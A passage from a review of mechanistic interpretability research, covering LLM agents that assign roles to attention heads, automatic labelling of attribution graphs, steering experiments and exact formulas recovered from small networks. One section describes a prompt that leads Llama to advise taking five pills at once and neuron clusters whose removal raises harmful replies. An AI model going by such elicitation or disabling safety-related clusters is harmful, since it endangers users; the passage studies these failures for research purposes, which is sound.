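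Two methods from 2026, Franco and colleagues' prompt-by-prompt tracing and the contrastive covariance method, also look for the causes of attention. The covariance method starts from a property the researcher chooses, such as binding, so it doesn't depend on whether an autoencoder has learned a suitable feature. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested binding as another way for Haiku to get from "1945" to "B". The model might mark the label and the date as belonging together, then use that mark to find the label directly.

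## A language-model agent that assigns roles to heads

In every case so far, people read the attention patterns or features, designed the test prompts and named the components. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this work to a language model. Their system receives a finished circuit and proposes a role for each head and MLP layer. Its explanations often resembled the published ones, but the team concluded that this resemblance is weak evidence that the system can analyse a circuit.

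### The agent's loop

The agent is Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, and it studies one component at a time. It starts with 20 prompts from the task, the component's layer and number, and the token position to examine. It also gets the component's attention patterns and logit lens results on ten prompts. (The logit lens, also used in the greater-than study, converts a component's output into scores for the next token.) The agent then works in rounds:

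1. It reads the latest results.
2. It writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chooses experiments to tell the hypotheses apart, and gives the purpose of each.

The agent can request attention patterns, logit lens scores and activation patching, on the original prompts or on new ones it writes. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the results. The agent's instructions require patching, because the other two tools can't show whether a component affects the model's answer. The loop ends when the agent submits a final role instead of requesting more experiments. On average, it took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

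The paper includes a trace for head 9.9, one of the name movers in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. In the first results, the head attended from the final "to" to the name of the person who wasn't giving anything, with weights of 0.81 to 0.87 in three examples, and strongly promoted that name. The agent's hypotheses included that the head finds the recipient, that it finds whoever isn't acting, and that it attends to a certain position. To compare these, the agent planned prompts with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), with the names in the opposite order, and with three people.

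The agent concluded that head 9.9 identifies the human recipient of an action. Patching had lowered the right name's probability by 0.08 to 0.16, and the head didn't respond when companies replaced people. This conclusion fits what the head does on these prompts, but other heads determine which name it picks out. In Wang's explanation, a name mover copies whichever name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads steer its attention away from the subject. The agent also concluded that head 9.9 carries structural information rather than the identity of a name, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the head's output promotes a specific name.

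The tools make this kind of mistake likely. Wang's team discovered the S-inhibition heads' role by path patching into the name movers' queries, but the agent's patching tool only reports changes in the model's final predictions. The agent also analyses each head without seeing its conclusions about the others. It can find out that a head affects the predictions and where that head attends, but it has no direct way to learn which later head uses that head's output.

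After the agent has described every component, Claude groups the descriptions by function, separately for each token position. It runs no experiments at this stage, so any mistake in the descriptions carries over into the groups.

### Scoring the agent against published roles

Haklay's team tested the system on six circuits that other researchers had already explained:

| Model | Task | Published groups | Components |
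|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Acronyms ("The Chief Executive Officer" → "CEO") | 3 | 8 heads |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | 2 | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 6 | 18 heads |
| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 heads |
| GPT-2 medium | Coloured objects (naming the colour of a listed object) | 3 | 27 heads |
| LLaMA-7B | Entity tracking (naming what is in a given box) | 4 | 64 heads |

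The IOI circuit for GPT-2 small leaves out the eight backup name movers. For each component, a judge model, GPT-5, read the agent's explanation and chose the published description that matched it best. The first score is the share of components that the judge matched to the right group. The second score is computed the same way from the agent's descriptions of whole groups.

The third score compares only the groupings, not the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in whatever way gives the most overlap. Suppose the published groups are {9.6, 9.9, 10.0} and {7.3, 7.9}, and the agent proposes {9.6, 9.9} and {10.0, 7.3, 7.9}. Only 10.0 is in the wrong group, so the score is 4 out of 5.

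As a baseline, the team gave Claude a fixed set of results for each component and asked it to assign the component a role in a single pass, without being able to request more results. The results came from running the same tools on ten of the prompts, with the activations for patching taken from ten randomly chosen prompts.

Both systems scored fairly high, though their answers rarely matched the published roles completely. The agent did about as well as the single pass, so designing its own experiments did not consistently improve its results.

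The experiments may have added little, or the scores may have been too coarse to show their effect. The judge only has to choose among two to seven descriptions. In the Greater-Than circuit, the published groups are the heads and the MLP layers, so a system could reproduce the grouping perfectly just by distinguishing the two types of component. The judge could also match the agent's description of head 9.9 to "name mover", since both describe a head that attends to the recipient and promotes that name.

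Haklay and colleagues argue that comparing final answers does not measure the agent's main advantage, its ability to test hypotheses on new kinds of prompts. On the IOI task, the agent tried a sentence in which a company sends a proposal to a client. An explanation that passes such a test is more useful than one based on the original prompts, even if the judge matches both to the same description.

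Agents have had more success with individual features. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose competing explanations of a feature and test them on targeted prompts. Its explanations were better than those from a single pass. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando didn't score the explanations against published head roles, so the two results don't conflict.

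### Errors in the reference answers

Some disagreements arose because the published role was doubtful. For example, Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. When the team checked the head on general text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The agent may have lost points for describing this head more accurately than the published label did.

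The label may still hold for the IOI task, for which Tigges and colleagues assigned it, because the head may attend to the previous token more reliably there than in general text. But the 42% result shows that the head doesn't always act as a "previous token head".

Entity tracking provided more evidence. Each prompt lists the object in each of several boxes, then ends with something like "Box F contains the". Earlier researchers had labelled 40 heads in LLaMA-7B as value fetchers, heads that find the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. Both of Haklay's systems disagreed with this label for several of the heads, so the team tested all 40 on 500 examples.

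Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the right object in more than half of the examples. Head 15.5 fits the label well, since it attended most to the right object 90% of the time and its output never favoured a wrong one. Head 24.5 did so only 17% of the time, and in 66% of the examples the token it promoted most was a wrong object from the prompt.

The team also replaced each head's output with its output on another prompt. If a head normally pushes the model away from the right object, this should raise that object's probability. For any head, the replacement raised it by at least one percentage point in no more than 18% of the examples. These results therefore don't show that the mislabelled heads usually lower the right object's probability. Those heads may contribute something other than the right object, or too little for one replacement to have a visible effect.

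### Recalling and guessing the answer

The system might also have known the answers already. Haklay's team gave Claude the name of the IOI circuit and one example sentence, without experimental results or web access, and asked what it knew. Claude named the study and correctly listed all of the three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, four induction heads and two previous token heads. Its only errors in these lists were two extra duplicate token heads, 1.4 and 2.2.

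GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit, but less accurately. For example, it listed 7.6 as an S-inhibition head and described two of the duplicate token heads as previous token heads.

This was easy to miss in the agent's work. Claude never said it recognised the task, rarely used the study's terms, and got some of the roles wrong even though it could recite them. In one exception, the single-pass system described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern.

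A model can also get close to a published answer without having memorised it. Claude repeatedly said that it didn't know the entity-tracking circuit and couldn't list its heads. It then suggested that some heads would link each object to its box, others would move this information, and late heads would look up the box in question and copy its object. This outline is broadly consistent with the published explanation, but most of it follows from the task, since any model that answers correctly has to connect boxes with objects somehow. With only four published descriptions to choose from, an informed guess can earn a good score.

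### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether Claude was relying on its memory of the IOI circuit, the team gradually corrupted the results it received. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

result shown = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

At α = 0, the agent is given the true results, and at α = 1 it is given only shuffled ones. If it were repeating the published roles from memory, the noise should make little difference to the roles it assigns.

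Accuracy barely changed up to about α = 0.7, then fell substantially for both the agent and the single pass. Memory alone therefore can't explain their performance, because a model that ignored the evidence would have been just as accurate at α = 1.

The stable scores at lower noise levels are harder to interpret, because they could come from memory or from results that were still readable. Suppose the logit lens gives the right name a probability of 0.9 on each of ten prompts, and shuffling moves this 0.9 to a random token (invented figures). At α = 0.7, the right name still gets at least 0.27 every time, while the misplaced 0.63 lands on a different token on each prompt. A careful reader could notice that the same name keeps appearing.

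The fall in accuracy at high noise also doesn't show that the agent could have found the roles without prior knowledge of them. Claude might have learned from its training data what kinds of heads the circuit contains, and use the results only to decide which kind each head is. Shuffling the results would then lower accuracy in the same way. Ruling this out requires testing the agent on circuits whose explanations could not have been in Claude's training data.

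### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a way to score a grouping without any published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should have little effect on the model's predictions. The team exchanged the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, and separately the value and output matrices, which determine what it writes. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average effect of the two swaps:

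distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after a swap. For predictions P and Q with average M, it equals ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL is the divergence that ACDC uses. It is zero when the swap doesn't change the predictions.

The team measured this distance for every pair of heads in a circuit, on 40 examples, and used it to calculate silhouette scores. For each head, let a be its average distance from the other heads in its group, and b its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, for instance, it is 0.33. A positive score means that the head is closer to its own group, and a negative one means that it would fit better elsewhere. The table gives the average over all heads:

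| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

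The published groups beat random ones on every task, so the swap test results match human analysts' judgments to some extent about which heads belong together. The agent's groups also beat random ones, but on average they score close to zero, and on entity tracking even the agent's best run has a negative score. The agent again has no consistent advantage over the single pass.

The silhouette score could still help in choosing between runs, which differed a lot. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published ones. The rank correlation was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.32 to 0.51 for three other tasks, but only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia-160M. The agent's best groupings scored higher than the published ones on three tasks, though this compares the best of fifteen attempts with a single human grouping.

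The distance has weaknesses as a measure of shared function. Two heads that barely affect the output can seem alike even if they do different things, because swapping them changes little. Two heads with the same role in different layers can seem different, because each has learned to read a residual stream that contains the outputs of a different set of earlier layers. Backup heads could also compensate for a swap and hide its effect.

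More fundamentally, the silhouette score depends only on how the agent groups the heads. If the agent correctly grouped the three name movers but described them as copying punctuation, the score would be the same. The team presents the test as a proof of concept that doesn't solve every problem they identified.

### Circuits that no model has read about

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the memory problem by using 84 small circuits with known roles. The circuits come from a collection built by other researchers, who compiled short programs into transformers, then trained a second transformer for each program to use the same components in the same way but with more natural weights. In one example, a two-layer model calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The first layer's MLP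 detects each "x", and a head in the second layer averages the results. The collection also includes two IOI circuits, which Khan's team left out because an agent might remember them.

Their agent, HyVE, resembles Haklay's but proposes one hypothesis at a time. It examines a component, states a hypothesis, and writes code to test it by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times. At the end, it gives each component one of five general labels, describes its role in words, and infers the task that the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues ran it with four different language models:

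| Model running the agent | Correct labels | Description score | Tasks identified | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The agent appears to be better at labelling a component's general type than at describing what it does in a particular circuit, although giving every component the most common label would be right 44% of the time. The description score ranges from 0 to 1 and allows partial credit, and no model scored above 0.59.

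The agent was weakest at testing its hypotheses. In a sample of 17 components, nearly all the hypotheses from the three stronger models followed from what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude wrote reliable code, but its tests more often left part of the hypothesis unchecked.

Testing improved the explanations. When Khan's team removed the testing stage, the share of tasks identified fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude, but by at most three points for the other two models. This is better evidence that experiments help than Haklay's comparison, because the roles were known for certain and the models couldn't have memorised them.

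Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running the same Claude model without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did (76.7%), but it intervened on the model being analyzed in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A score based only on the inferred task would not reflect these differences in the quality of the analysis.

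Chenhao Tan, whose group builds agents that check other agents' interpretability research, said in his 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting agents' work rather than getting them to run experiments.

The circuits in Khan's benchmark average two components each and are much simpler than those in ordinary language models. The team therefore also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or seems to use, to add three numbers. The study that identified this circuit appeared after the models' reported training cutoff. Some of the components look important through the logit lens but have little effect when researchers intervene on them, so an agent that skips or misreads the causal tests will assign them a role they don't have.

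Three human raters judged the descriptions. With Claude, the agent got eight right and two partly right. With GPT-5.4, it got six right, three partly right and one wrong. With Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, it got one right and seven wrong, mostly because it described signals that merely accompany the answer as causes of it.

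## Automatic labelling of attribution graphs

The agents built by Haklay's and Khan's teams study one component at a time, which is practical for a circuit of a few dozen heads. But a pruned attribution graph can contain hundreds of features, which analysts normally sort into supernodes by hand. Three recent methods automate this sorting, each using different evidence to group features: what the features respond to and affect, how they behave on specially written prompts, or how a language model describes them.

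### Three ways to group features

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group parts of the model by their causes and effects. Their system works on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and uses the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. For each prompt, it computes two lists of numbers per neuron:

- how much token i contributed to the neuron's activation: xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ
- how much the neuron contributed to the score of possible answer j: m · ∂ℓⱼ/∂m

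Here xᵢ is the vector for token i, m is the neuron's activation, and ℓⱼ is the logit of answer j. The first list covers the whole prompt because Arora and colleagues found that the eight tokens before a neuron activates explain its activation well only in the model's first three layers.

The system then proceeds as follows:

1. For every pair of neurons, it measures how similar their input lists are and how similar their output lists are. It sets negative similarities to zero, takes the harmonic mean of the two, and averages the result over prompts.
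2. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, divides the neurons into a number of clusters that the researchers choose (64 for questions about state capitals).
3. A language model writes several descriptions of each cluster's inputs and outputs. A second model tries to predict the cluster's actual numbers from each description, and the system keeps the description that allows the best predictions.
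4. Another language model condenses the results into a label of a few words.

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 (invented figures), their ordinary average is 0.5 but their harmonic mean is 0.18. Using it separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs when the researchers applied k-means, a common clustering algorithm, directly to the lists. The silhouette score, which Haklay's team also used, was 0.19, compared with 0.02 for k-means. But the score is based on the same lists as the clusters, so it isn't independent evidence that the clusters are right.

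Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, instead observe how features behave on new sentences. They first posted the method in November 2025, and tested it on Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder:

1. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt, such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and writes four or five short sentences about them. One of these probes is "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
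2. A program records where each feature is most active in each probe.
3. Fixed rules give the feature one of four roles. It may detect one particular word, respond to several words related to one concept, or be active across much of the sentence, which suggests a relationship. If it comes from layer 7 or later and peaks on function words such as "is", it is a "say X" feature, where X is a nearby content word.
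4. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

One layer 20 feature shows why the probes help. In the original prompt, it is active only on "is", so it might just detect that word. Across the probes, it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so the rules label it "Say (capital)". Researchers can check which rule produced any label, though Birardi and Paulo tuned the rules by hand on a few pilot graphs.

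The simplest method comes from Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, who also used Gemma-2-2B, with a separate transcoder for each layer. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each feature from five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses most. The same model then sorts the descriptions in three passes:

1. It reads the 50 most influential features and proposes groups, leaving out any features that seem irrelevant.
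2. It goes through the rest in batches of 50, adding each feature to an existing group or leaving it ungrouped. It rarely creates a new group at this stage.
3. It merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

Automatic labelling costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with around 585. GPT-5 mini receives the original prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens, but not the graph's edges or each feature's layer and position. It therefore can't work backwards from the output as a human analyst often does.

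### Testing whether a label fits its group

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. The prompts covered topics such as currencies, grammar and simple sums. For every group, human or automatic, a language model first wrote a description based on the descriptions of its members. The researchers then used two tests:

- In feature detection, a model reads the group's description and picks the one feature out of ten that belongs to the group.
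- In text detection, it picks the five passages out of ten that activate features in the group.

| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | – | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups match the human ones on text detection and do better on feature detection. However, feature detection favours the automatic method, which groups features with similar descriptions and is then tested on whether those descriptions match. A person might group two features because they do the same job in the graph, even if the passages that activate them look different.

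The jump to 93.4% may also come from how the test chooses its nine wrong options, which are features that the method left ungrouped. Once the method has sorted the whole graph, few related features remain to serve as plausible wrong options. This would explain why the score stayed between 80.8% and 83.1% when the method sorted the top 50, 100, 150 or 200 features, and rose only when it sorted them all.

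Arora and colleagues compared an expert's and a language model's descriptions of the same eight groups, which people had made for the Dallas question. They scored each description by how well the numbers a model predicted from it correlated with the actual numbers. The expert and the language model averaged about the same for inputs (0.78 and 0.77), but the language model did better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). However, the language model had an advantage because its score for each group was the best of 20 attempts.

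### Accurate labels that don't explain addition

A label can describe a supernode well without explaining what the model does. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems and had a language model classify the labels of the resulting 1,885 supernodes. About 65% of the labels referred to something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% referred to a number that the supernode promotes. Only 12 labels, less than 1%, described a step in the arithmetic.

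The label "plus sign" doesn't explain any method of addition, whether or not Gemma-2-2B adds by the two routes that Lindsey's team found in Haiku. Even so, the groups in a sample of 20 addition graphs scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. The researchers conclude that these tests measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

Arora and colleagues got more informative labels for addition, such as "sums near 42". They computed their lists on 10,000 sums, whereas Patel's descriptions came from passages of general text. The plot for the "sums near 42" cluster shows it is mostly active when the sum is around 40 or 140.

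These labels describe when a cluster is active, but it is harder to show that the cluster affects the answer. For 18 + 24, the researchers tried both zeroing and doubling each cluster, and 42 was always the most likely answer. With "sums near 42" set to zero, the model still gave 42 a probability of 93.8%. Removing a cluster labelled "correct even operand sums" raised the probabilities of the odd answers 41 and 43, as expected, but only to 2.8% and 1.5%. Arora and colleagues believe that the model adds by combining many rough rules. If so, removing one rule would rarely change the answer, and testing clusters one at a time can't show what they do together.

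### Steering with the labelled groups

The evidence is stronger for questions about capitals, where researchers know which intermediate step to look for. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half requiring a US state as the intermediate step and half requiring a country. Their method produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two others, it missed features for the state or country that were in the graph, and in the last, the pruned graph contained no such features.

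GPT-5 mini could probably predict which state or country should appear, and its instructions were to preserve intermediate reasoning steps. But it was supposed to name groups only from the feature descriptions, and the researchers also tested the groups on Gemma. Setting the intermediate group to zero lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling it raised the probability, even on prompts Gemma had originally got wrong.

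Arora and colleagues tested their clusters in Llama on the Dallas question, which Llama normally answers with "Austin" (96.5% probability). Most clusters had little effect when set to zero, including several with labels about other states, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids". But zeroing "capital city first token" made Llama answer "Texas" (93.4%), as Haiku did when Lindsey's team suppressed similar features. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. That cluster's short label is better than the description behind it, which gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location.

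Birardi and Paulo tested their labels by swapping answers, as Lindsey's team had done with Texas and California. For example, they suppressed the groups for Indiana and its capital while amplifying those for Minnesota and its capital. For comparison, they did the same with random features from the same layers. In the swaps between US states, the random features removed the original answer nearly as often as the labelled groups did (83% versus 93%). On questions about books, products and paintings, the random features removed it more often than the labelled groups, so removing an answer is a poor test of a label.

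Producing the intended new answer is much harder. The table shows how often that answer appeared in the model's continuation. For the last column, the researchers ignored the labels and chose the most influential features until their total influence matched that of the labelled features.

| Questions | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
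| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The figures for labelled groups use the best of up to seven combinations of groups for each swap, with the strength adjusted when the default failed. With all the groups at the default strength, the success rates were only 31.4%, 6.7%, 23.5% and 4.4%. The figures for random sets use the best of three sets for each swap, also with adjusted strength, but without the same choice of combinations. The table therefore somewhat overstates the advantage of the labels. The advantage is still large on the state questions without this selection, because using only the state and capital groups at the default strength worked in 43.6% of swaps. Adding the city group lowered this to 31.5%.

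For the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo could also compare their groups with a person's. They used Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point:

| Features amplified for Dallas | Successful swaps out of 49 | Average number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 | 100 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |

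The automatic groups succeeded about as often as the human ones, but used 24 times as many features. The person had apparently found a few features that were enough to change the answer, while many in the automatic groups may not have been needed. Similarly, the automatic method placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in supernodes, whereas the person used 21. This helps explain the automatic version's higher completeness score (0.83 against 0.70), because every ungrouped feature counts as error.

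In an earlier version of the comparison, swaps using the 200 most influential features succeeded 82% of the time, but the experiment had given those features the automatic labels and used the labels to choose which features to amplify. Without the labels, swaps using the same 200 features succeeded only 2% of the time.

Some failed swaps reveal labels that are slightly wrong. Birardi and Paulo amplified a "company" group to change the model's answer from the founder of the company behind Windows to the founder of Oculus. The model began describing the Oculus Rift instead of naming Palmer Luckey. They concluded that the group represented the product rather than the company.

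### Labels for a harmful answer

Arora and colleagues also used their system on a case where the mechanism wasn't already known. Other researchers had found a prompt that sometimes makes Llama give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, the user complains about "ridiculous" advice, says they have five pills left and can't remember which to take next, and asks for a quick answer. In one reply, the model recommends taking all five at once.

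The researchers analysed about 150 variants of this prompt and divided the neurons into 20 clusters. They then set each cluster to zero or doubled it on the original prompt, and had a language model judge 50 replies for each change. Without any change, 28% of replies were harmful.

| Cluster label | Harmful replies, cluster removed | Harmful replies, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
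| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |

Removing the "pills safety redirect" cluster made harmful advice much more common, which fits its label. The cluster that responds to "ridiculous" was also a useful discovery, because it links a seemingly minor word to the model's failure. Across the prompt variants, both clusters' activity correlated with how often the model gave harmful advice.

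The last three labels are misleading. Removing the "medication safety deflection" cluster eliminated harmful replies, removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, and doubling "safety refusal trigger" made them more than twice as common. One likely reason is that the system labels a cluster by its effect on the first word of the reply, while the harm depends on the whole reply. Someone who relied only on these labels to choose which neurons to disable could make the model more dangerous.

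### Searching 1,000 graphs

Cheap labelling lets researchers look for interesting graphs without choosing a behaviour in advance. Patel and colleagues tried this on 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, half of them with an extra sentence of context. They kept only passages where Gemma's most likely next word was correct but had a probability of at most 80%, and excluded those where the next word was a function word such as "the". At about 5 cents per graph, labelling 1,000 graphs would cost around $50.

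GPT-5.4 then read the labels for each graph, along with descriptions of some influential features, and gave the graph five scores from 1 to 10. The scores covered:

- hidden intermediate concepts or reasoning in several steps
- several possible answers competing in parallel
- abstract concepts rather than particular words
- a mechanism that a knowledgeable person wouldn't expect
- any other interesting structure

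The researchers used these scores to select 10 graphs for human review, and found two of them interesting.

In one example, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Many active features related to rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that it was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the model might need the river features just to predict "Fork". To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could suppress those features and check whether the model still writes "Fork" but no longer follows it with the name of a river.

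In the other prompt, the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes* had won the Academy Award for Best, and the model predicted "Animated". Its other likely answers were also award categories, and the graph had a separate supernode for each, including one for documentaries. The researchers interpret this as the model considering several continuations in parallel.

People reviewed only 10 of the 1,000 graphs, so finding two interesting ones doesn't mean that the other 998 were uninteresting. GPT-5.4 could also judge a graph only by its labels and descriptions. If these were as uninformative as the ones for addition, it could have rejected a graph with an unusual mechanism.

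## The forms of explanation that circuit analysis produces

Automatic labelling produces short names for groups of features, while the study of indirect object identification produced a three-step algorithm and a diagram of 26 attention heads. Both are explanations, but they make different predictions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into an algorithm and a mapping that shows where in the network each step happens. Forms of explanation differ in how precisely they specify each part.

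### Steps, diagrams and narratives

A plain-language list of steps, such as the three-step rule for indirect objects, describes the algorithm but may not map the steps to model components. The list predicts the model's answers, so prompts on which the model answers differently refute it. But correct predictions don't show that the model follows the steps, since another algorithm could give the same answers.

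A diagram of component roles and information flow shows what each component does and where its output goes. Researchers can use it to predict what will happen when they cut a connection or replace a component's output, and it is wrong if the information takes another route. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) presents such a diagram for how Llama 3 8B completes prompts like "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. The circuit is 96% faithful on average across the four basic operations, but the diagram doesn't explain how the MLP layers subtract.

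A narrative over supernodes links each step to a group of features, as in the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. If the account is right, replacing the Texas features with another state's should change the answer to match, and substituting the California features did produce "Sacramento". Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, object that methods based on such features get readable circuits by abstracting away computations that researchers only partly understand. The circuits may therefore reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model.

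### A formula recovered from the weights

An early example of a much more exact explanation comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 + 20, for example, the answer is 7. From the weights and activations, they worked out that the network treats numbers as rotations around a circle:

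1. The embedding turns each input a into sin(wₖa) and cos(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113. The network does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs with trigonometric identities, such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score of approximately Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where αₖ is a constant for each k.

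Every cosine in the last step reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network needs several values of k because a single value barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. For example, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998 at k = 14, but −0.99 at k = 35.

The formula predicts about 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair of inputs, and accounts for 95% of their variation. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the network's already tiny error. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's scores greatly increased the error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The explanation would have been wrong if the network had still added well without the five frequencies, or badly with only those five.

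A close fit is convincing only if rival formulas fit worse. Other researchers later found networks that solve the same task with a different algorithm, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes both. The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found, adds the two angles, while the "pizza" algorithm adds the two points on the circle as vectors. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), each algorithm's formula explained 81% of the variation in artificial scores generated with the other's.

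A more specific test uses the difference a − b, which affects the right answer's score strongly in a pizza network but only slightly in a clock network. When a − b was held fixed, 85% of the variation in that score remained in a clock network, compared with 17% in a pizza network.

### A causal model matched to activations

Researchers can also start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for it. In the causal abstraction framework, they write the algorithm as a causal model with a few variables, then look for the part of the network's activations that holds each variable. To test the match, they change a variable in the causal model, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the answers. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of changes for which the answers agree.

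*Arithmetic in the Wild* studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle, so it might answer by moving six places around that circle. It might instead add 6 to 8, the number for August, to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

The researchers first located the variables with distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions in the residual stream. If h is the activation on the original prompt, h′ the activation on another prompt, and R a matrix with the learned directions as its columns, the method replaces h with h + RRᵀ(h′ − h). This changes only the part of the activation that lies along the learned directions. For example, inserting the starting month from a question about October into "two months after April" should produce "December". Such swaps worked more than 95% of the time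 just before the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, swapping an input worked much less often, but swapping the result worked almost every time, so this layer seems to combine the two inputs.

Next, they swapped results between tasks. Inserting the result of "6 + 8 =" into questions about months made the model answer "February". Inserting results from month questions into sums made the model answer with the predicted number, or unexpectedly with that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but led the model to output different numbers, which would not happen if layer 18 computed only a position on a twelve-month circle.

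The swaps between tasks are stronger evidence than the high accuracy within each task. The search chooses directions that make the causal model's predictions come true, so the accuracy within a task is partly a result of the search itself. But the search learned the directions for each task separately, so the fitting did not require sums and months to be interchangeable. The method is also limited to testing algorithms that someone has proposed, and Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to choose them.

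### Many heuristics instead of one algorithm

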